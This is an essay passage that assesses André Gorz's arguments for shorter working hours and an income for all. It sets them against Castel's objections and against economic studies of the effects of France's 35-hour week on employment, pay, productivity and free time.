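Gorz commented on the demand for 35 hours shortly before it became law. The Swiss journalist Thomas Schaffroth interviewed him in 1997, and a Zurich weekly published the conversation in January 1998. In the French translation, *Quel type de travail prend fin ?* (Gorz, 2017), he says that a union demand for 35 or 32 hours loses its meaning if the unions don't set the conditions of the cut. Half of all workers, he argued, were already in insecure jobs or part-time jobs they had not chosen. A shorter full-time week does not help someone whose contract is about to end or who wants more hours than she can get. He therefore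 wanted a social income for all workers, whether or not they had a job at the time.

His figure of "half" is doubtful. He said that 55% of workers in England were in insecure jobs and that the share was nearly the same in Italy, Germany and France. But the French study he then cited found that 55% of people aged 25 to 39 had been unemployed at least once in recent years, which doesn't show how many were in insecure jobs at the time. His warning would still apply if the share were lower, because it concerns anyone without a stable full-time job whose hours could be cut.

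A direct verdict from Gorz on the laws after they took effect is harder to find. *Pour en finir avec le travail* (Duval and Fremeaux, 1998) describes a visit to him for an issue dated June 1998, the month the first law passed, but does not mention the 35 hours. In this account, he regards the left's struggle to bring back full wage employment as an illusion. He says that hours can no longer measure work, because people now spend more time acquiring their skills than using them.

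Gorz was still pursuing that thought after the second law. In *Dialogue avec André Gorz* (Gorz and Vincent, 2001), Jean-Marie Vincent disputes Gorz's view that Marx's law of value, which ties the value of goods to the labour time needed to make them, was ceasing to hold. *Vivre une vie qui ne se vit pas* (2012), an account of their debates, concludes that capital now resists shorter hours more from a will to dominate people than from a wish to exploit their labour. Someone who doubts that hours still measure work has less reason to care whether the legal week is 39 or 35 hours, though this is an inference about Gorz's interests rather than his own judgement.

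### From a duty to work to an income for all

In 1991 Gorz called a universal allowance a second-best option with two basic faults, but by the time of the Schaffroth interview he had changed his mind about unconditional income.

One objection was that the allowance would shut people out of public life. Paying people to stay out of the economy does not give them anything else to do in public. Those who love money and efficiency would have the economy and most of the influence to themselves, while those living on the allowance would be left with private pursuits. Gorz wanted paid work to shrink for everyone at once, while unions and public bodies opened up other activities.

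His other objection concerned fairness. Some work has to be done, and in the ancient Greek city, women and slaves did it so that citizens could be free. Gorz argued that if people are to be equal, nobody should carry that burden for others, so nobody should be excused from their share, which an unconditional allowance would do. He proposed to make income independent of how long people work, while still requiring them to work at some point.

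He still held this view in 1995 and added an argument about power. He argued that employees can bargain over their wages and strike for them, whereas parliament sets an allowance at the same rate for everybody, and the people who depend on it most have no means of pressing for more. So he preferred payments tied to a negotiated wage, such as Aznar's second cheque, and suggested that people might qualify by working a minimum number of hours over three or four years. He cited Denmark, where an employee could hand over her job to an unemployed person for a year and still receive more than 70% of her pay. He also cited the Beck department store in Munich, where staff chose their hours each month and their pay stayed level as long as they reached the agreed average by the end of the year.

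Two years later he wanted the income to be unconditional and high enough to live on. His main reason in the interview was freedom. Jobs were becoming intermittent, he said, and people should be able to use the gaps as they liked. If an office first had to approve their plans to study, bring up children or go into politics, the free time would become another job under official supervision. He also asked who would buy the goods if firms paid fewer and fewer people to make them. An income for everyone would distribute what the machines produced. He admitted that a sufficient income was out of reach for now because big companies paid hardly any tax, and he looked to the Netherlands and Denmark for steps on the way.

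Gorz had earlier answered the charge of bureaucracy by saying that pension funds already kept such records, which was fair as far as counting hours went. Judging how people spend their time off is much more intrusive, and on this he came to agree with his opponents.

Gorz left the objection about fairness largely unanswered. If hours no longer measure work, it makes little sense to demand 20,000 of them from each person, and this may be why he gave up the duty to work. But a hospital night shift still lasts a certain number of hours, and somebody has to work it. With an unconditional income, that person might be better paid because she could refuse, but the burden would no longer be shared as Gorz had thought equality required. Marty and Holemans count both the universal income and shorter hours as self-management of time. That describes what Gorz hoped for in both periods, but it understates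 the change in his thinking, because in 1991 he had thought that people gained their claim on society by doing a share of the necessary work.

### Castel's objection

Castel (2013), in *Salariat ou revenu d'existence ?*, regrets this turn but agrees with Gorz about working hours. Nineteenth-century workers worked 70 or 80 hours a week, and French employees worked 40 by the late 1930s. Castel sees no reason why their successors should not work 30 or 20, as long as jobs still provide security and rights.

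Over a century, he argues, unions and governments attached labour law, pensions and sickness insurance to employment, and this turned the wage earner from a commodity into a citizen with a recognised place. Gorz had known it. In 1994 he wrote that women and the children of peasants sought paid work because it freed them from the closed world of family and village. Castel thinks he later forgot half of his own argument. He adds that work was hardly vanishing, since employment in the European Union grew by 16% between 1997 and 2007. (His figure for France, nearly a million extra jobs or 17%, cannot be right, because the country had more than 20 million jobs.)

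Gorz could answer that he was counting hours, and that the number of jobs can rise while total hours fall. This answer only partly helps him, because with 16% more people in work, total hours fall only if average hours per person drop by more than about 14%. In 1997 he had also described an industry that was abolishing work and wage labour altogether, and the figures don't support that.

Castel's two objections to the income itself are harder to answer. He argues that a "sufficient" income would have to be near the minimum wage, and that no government could find the money when France was struggling to raise 2 billion euros for a benefit worth less than half as much. In 2013 the minimum wage was about 1,120 euros a month after contributions. Paying it to 50 million adults would have cost some 670 billion euros a year, close to a third of national output, before any savings on other benefits.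 Castel concludes that parliament would pass only a small allowance. Employers could then draw on a reserve of people whom the state already partly supported, and pay them less.

Gorz saw the same danger. In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* he insisted on a sufficient income because it would let people turn down bad jobs, whereas a low one would subsidise the employers who offered them. He and Castel therefore agreed about what a low allowance would do, but disagreed about whether a sufficient one was achievable. Gorz described the direction policy should take but gave no budget for it. Cost is a less decisive objection than Castel makes it, however, because full pay for 1,000 hours a year would also need a public fund to provide more than a third of people's income, and Castel was willing to see hours fall even further.

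Gorz's stronger reply is that the protections Castel defends were already failing people who moved in and out of work. Castel concedes that these protections had lost much of their force since the 1970s. He wanted to rebuild them through schemes the CGT and the CFDT were developing to let employees keep their rights when they changed jobs. Gorz had asked for something very similar in 1995, when he called for a continuous income for people who worked intermittently, with unions bargaining over the terms.

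## What did the 35-hour week do, and how far does it test Gorz's case?

The usual estimate is that the Aubry laws created 300,000 to 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002. Askenazy (2013), in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, explains that economists reached it by comparing firms that had moved to 35 hours with similar firms still at 39. Firms that took the early relief under the first law had 6 to 9% more staff than they would otherwise have had. Firms that moved under the second law, or without the relief, had about 3% more. The economists then applied each rate to all the firms that had moved in that way.

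Before 2000, however, firms chose whether to shorten their hours. Stéphane Carcillo, an economist at Sciences Po in Paris, told a National Assembly inquiry that the firms that volunteered had probably been growing faster than the rest anyway. The inquiry's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (Romagnan, 2014), also records a reply from Frédéric Lerais of the research institute IRES, who said the researchers had matched firms by sector and growth. But matching can only account for what the records contain. Firms that already planned to hire had the best reason to sign up, since the relief required them to take on 6% more staff.

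The laws' supporters had hoped for 700,000 jobs but got about half as many, partly because most small firms stayed at 39 hours and partly because hours fell less than planned. Askenazy puts the average cut in the private sector at 5 to 6%, or about two hours a week. Some employers redefined working time. Supermarkets stopped counting cashiers' breaks of three minutes an hour as work, so a nominal four-hour cut was really 2.25 hours.

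### How much was due to the tax relief?

Employers' contributions fell at the same time as hours, and cheaper labour can create jobs on its own. The OFCE, a French economic research institute, tried to separate the two effects with a model of the whole economy. Its economist Éric Heyer told the inquiry that a two-hour cut with 10.5 billion euros of relief should create 320,000 jobs, and the relief alone 124,000. On those figures, shorter hours account for about 60% of the jobs.

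Askenazy reports another calculation, based on the effects of earlier relief on low wages, that attributes 200,000 to 300,000 jobs to the Aubry relief alone. That would mean shorter hours created few of the jobs. He considers the estimate fragile because the 35-hour firms were mostly large ones with few workers on the minimum wage. Attac goes further and maintains that no reasonable economist can attribute the jobs to the relief.

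In the newest research, the relief plays a much larger part than Attac allows. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. The law required the larger firms to adopt the 35-hour week two years earlier, so Carcillo's objection about volunteers has much less force here. The obligation did not change the number of jobs in the larger firms, but it lowered their total hours by 6%.

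The researchers separated the effect of shorter hours from that of the relief by using two differences between firms. Firms with many full-time staff had more hours to cut, and firms with many low-paid staff could claim more relief. On its own, shortening the week without changing monthly pay reduced employment by 4%. The relief offset the whole loss, at a gross cost of 63% of a year's wage for each job saved.

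These results don't rule out the older ones. Small firms could also claim relief if they cut their hours voluntarily, so the comparison measures what the obligation added but misses much of the incentive's effect. It also leaves out firms with more than 48 employees, where the 35-hour week was most common. Early volunteers who had promised to hire may therefore have created some jobs. But the study is strong evidence that forcing other firms to cut hours without such a promise created no jobs.

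Gorz's second cheque was meant to keep hourly labour costs from rising. In France the hourly wage went up, and the relief covered about 60% of the increase in the firms that Carry and colleagues studied. The shorter week by itself reduced employment, which supports his concern about labour costs. Nobody knows whether firms would have hired more if a public fund had covered the whole increase.

### Other studies that found no new jobs

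Estevão and Sá (2008) also compared employees of large and small firms before and after the law. They found that total employment did not change but turnover rose as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. Askenazy objects that they treat all large firms as having moved to 35 hours in 2000 and all small ones as having stayed at 39. In fact, many large firms had not moved and some small ones had, which makes any effect of the law, good or bad, harder to detect.

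Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. The region belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918 and still has two extra public holidays. Employers there could count those days towards the cut in hours, so they needed to reduce the week only to 35 hours and 21 minutes. If shorter hours created jobs, the region should have gained fewer than the rest of the country, but Chemin and Wasmer found no significant difference.

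The difference in hours between Alsace-Moselle and the rest of France was only about 1%, so even perfect work-sharing would have changed employment by about 1%, which is hard to detect in a survey. Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, notes that Chemin and Wasmer's results are compatible with some 155,000 new jobs in France as a whole. He also found a programming error that put every worker whose firm's size was missing into the group of large firms, which in four of the years meant everybody. Once he had corrected this and allowed for the many residents who work across the border, he found that hours had fallen as much in Alsace-Moselle as elsewhere. Chemin and Wasmer, in *Débats sur les 35h*, list a reply to Godechot and an erratum. If his correction is right, comparing the region with the rest of France cannot show whether the 35-hour week created jobs.

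The 35-hour week was one of several national cuts in working hours in Europe. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2023), in *The employment effects of working time reductions*, examined five such cuts made between 1995 and 2007, comparing sectors where many workers had long hours with sectors where few did. In the more affected sectors, hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment did not increase. Sector figures include new firms and people who change employer, which comparisons between existing firms can miss. But the study's results are averages across countries, and most countries that shortened the week offered employers no relief. Portugal, which offered none, cut the week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996. Asai, Lopes and Tondini, in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, found that the affected Portuguese firms hired less and produced less, although output per hour rose.

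Germany is more awkward for Gorz because he used it as an example of a country already sharing out its work. Askenazy cites research by Jennifer Hunt on the shorter weeks that German unions won in the later 1980s. Hourly wages rose enough to make up for the lost hours, and Hunt found no benefit for employment.

### Pay, productivity and the pace of work

Romagnan reports that three quarters of the employees who moved to 35 hours before 2000, and half of those who moved later, got slower pay rises as part of the deal. Askenazy reports that basic monthly pay grew by about one percentage point less than in similar firms. In effect, employees gave up part of their future rises for more free time, which is close to what Gorz had recommended to the trade unionists at his seminar. A few employees may have lost as much as 30% of their monthly pay where counting hours over the year ended overtime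 pay.

Hourly productivity rose. In the firms that Carry and colleagues studied, total hours fell by 6% and output, measured as value added, by only 1%, so each hour produced about 5% more. After allowing for labour and equipment, they estimate that efficiency rose by 2%. Much of the rest probably comes from using the same equipment for fewer hours of labour. Gorz had expected people to get more done per hour and warned that this would hold down hiring.

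Part of the gain came from new schedules. After the cut, more than half of employees worked hours that followed the firm's workload. In many firms, then, counting hours over the year met the employer's needs rather than giving workers the long breaks Gorz had wanted.

The evidence on how hard people worked is mixed. Askenazy writes that a large majority of employees felt their work had become more intense, especially where new recruits went to other departments. Yet when occupational physicians interviewed 50,000 workers in 2002 and 2003, those with shorter hours reported less time pressure and more help from colleagues. They also reported more irregular schedules. Some of them had enjoyed better conditions before the cut.

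Public hospitals, which brought in the 35-hour week without enough new staff, had the most trouble. By the end of 2007, hospital staff had saved up about 3.5 million days of leave they had not been able to take, and the state had put off paying for 23 million hours of overtime. Gorz had used the hospital as his example of a workplace that must hire when hours fall.

### Who gained the free time?

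By 2003, nearly 60% of private-sector employees worked in firms with a 35-hour week. The share was about 85% in firms with more than 200 employees, half in those with 20 to 50, and a quarter in those with 20 or fewer. The extra free time therefore went mainly to people in large firms, not to everyone alike as Gorz had wanted.

The effects also depended on employees' rank. Managers and most technicians kept control of their work and received extra days off, which women managers especially valued. Manual and clerical workers more often had to accept irregular hours, and unskilled women reported much more pressure. Boisard's *Working Time Policy in France* (2004) also concludes that the laws widened inequalities among employees.

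The new jobs followed the same pattern. *Working Time Reduction, Employment, and Productivity*, an earlier account of the study by Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, reports that firms made up for the shorter hours of higher-skilled staff entirely by hiring more of them. Lower-skilled workers lost both hours and jobs. This supports Gorz's claim that cutting hours in skilled work would create the most openings, but the hiring did little for the unemployed people without qualifications whom he wanted to bring in.

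Estevão and Sá found signs that women benefited from the shorter week, but none that men did. Askenazy reports that both partners had their hours cut in fewer than a third of working couples. When a wife's hours fell, her husband tended to work about half an hour less, but wives did not change their hours when their husbands' fell. The inquiry found that fathers took on somewhat more of the childcare while women still did most of the housework, roughly as Gorz had expected from shorter hours alone.

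Two surveys asked employees how they used the time they gained, one of about 1,600 people at the end of 2000 and another of 500 in June 2002. About half rested more. Many spent more time with their children, and about 40% in the first survey used less paid childcare, though about a third needed more because their schedules had become irregular. Around half did more gardening and home improvement. Fewer than 20% spent more time on holiday, and only a small minority went to restaurants or the cinema more often.

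Gardening and repairs are autonomous activities in Gorz's sense, and the answers give little support to the fear that people would spend the extra time shopping. They show little of the study, art or mutual help he also had in mind, but he thought a 35-hour week was still too long for that. The larger survey covered only people who had moved to shorter hours under the Robien law or the first Aubry law, when the cuts were largest and firms had to hire. The Labour Ministry never repeated it for those who moved later.

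### Did the amount of work shrink?

Gorz had forecast that the volume of work would fall by 30 to 40% within fifteen to twenty years of 1987, but in France it rose. According to Romagnan's figures, total employment grew from 24.0 million in 1997 to 27.0 million in 2007, an increase of 12.6%. Askenazy estimates that annual hours per employee fell by 5% between 1995 and 2007. Together these figures imply that total hours worked in France were about 7% higher in 2007 than ten years earlier (1.126 × 0.95 = 1.07).

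Official estimates put total hours worked in Germany at about 60 billion in 1991, the first full year after reunification, and about 61 billion in 2024, so both figures include the eastern states. The total fell somewhat until the mid-2000s and then recovered, but the fall was never close to 30%.

Gorz's forecast went wrong in France mainly because he expected the microchip to raise productivity faster than it did. Output grew by about 27% between 1997 and 2007, or 2.4% a year, not far above the 2% he had assumed. If total hours rose by 7%, output per hour grew by about 18%, or 1.7% a year, whereas he had expected 3 to 4%. At 1.7% a year, cutting the working year from 1,600 hours to 1,000 without loss of pay would take about 28 years.

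Harribey (2026) makes a similar point about the whole world in *Gorz contre lui-même ?*, a July 2026 review of a new edition of *L'immatériel*, Gorz's 2003 book on the knowledge economy. He objects to a passage about a continually shrinking workforce, replying that the number of wage earners worldwide is still growing while labour productivity is hardly rising any more. The growing number of wage earners is weak evidence against a forecast about rich countries, because much of the increase comes from population growth and from people leaving family farms. The point about productivity is more damaging, and Harribey, an economist, makes it even though he wants shorter hours himself.

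Many economists reject work-sharing on principle. They say it rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Askenazy cites a 1991 version of the objection by Richard Layard and colleagues. In their account, if shorter hours reduce unemployment, inflation rises, and the government then lets unemployment go back up to control it. The country ends up with as many people out of work as before and less output.

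A defender of Gorz can answer that he never treated the amount of work as fixed, since his four-year calculations let it vary with output and productivity. Muet (2014), in *Commission d’enquête sur l’impact sociétal, social, économique et financier*, adds that annual hours have fallen since the industrial revolution while productivity has risen. Countries have therefore long taken part of their growth as free time. The Socialists' advisers thought there was little danger of inflation in 1997, when unemployment was 12.5%.

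This is a good defence of shorter hours as a way of using growth, but it doesn't show that a law cutting hours creates jobs. Whether it does depends on how labour costs, productivity and the supply of people with the right skills change. Layard's argument also gets stronger as unemployment falls, so a country that kept cutting hours towards 1,000 a year would eventually have to do it for the free time.

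### How much of Gorz's plan did France try?

France cut the legal working week once, by about 10%, and actual hours fell by little more than half that. It introduced neither a second cheque nor a lifetime account. The reform therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how firms respond when they have to raise hourly pay, but very little about what life would be like working 1,000 hours a year.

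The 35-hour week offers a limited test of Gorz's claim that employers absorb small cuts in hours and hire only after large ones. Boisard reports that the 2.5% cut of 1982 raised employment by an estimated 0.2 to 0.4%. The Aubry laws cut hours by 5 to 6%. If the usual figure of 350,000 jobs is right, which is about 2% of private employment, they raised employment more for each hour removed than the 1982 cut did. If Carry and colleagues' result holds for the whole economy, the Aubry laws did no better.

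The experiment was also short. The right returned to power in 2002, before the laws had fully reached small firms. In 2003 and 2004 it extended the relief to firms that had stayed at 39 hours, and raised the yearly limit on overtime from 130 hours to 220. A 39-hour week requires fewer than 190 hours of overtime a year, so a firm could now keep one permanently by paying overtime. In 2005 an unpaid "solidarity day" raised the full-time year from 1,600 hours to 1,607. Most firms that had already moved to 35 hours kept their agreements because they valued the flexible schedules.

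The legal week is still 35 hours. In the inquiry's report, employers with at least ten staff put the actual week of full-time employees at 35.6 hours, while employees put it at about 39, counting regular overtime.
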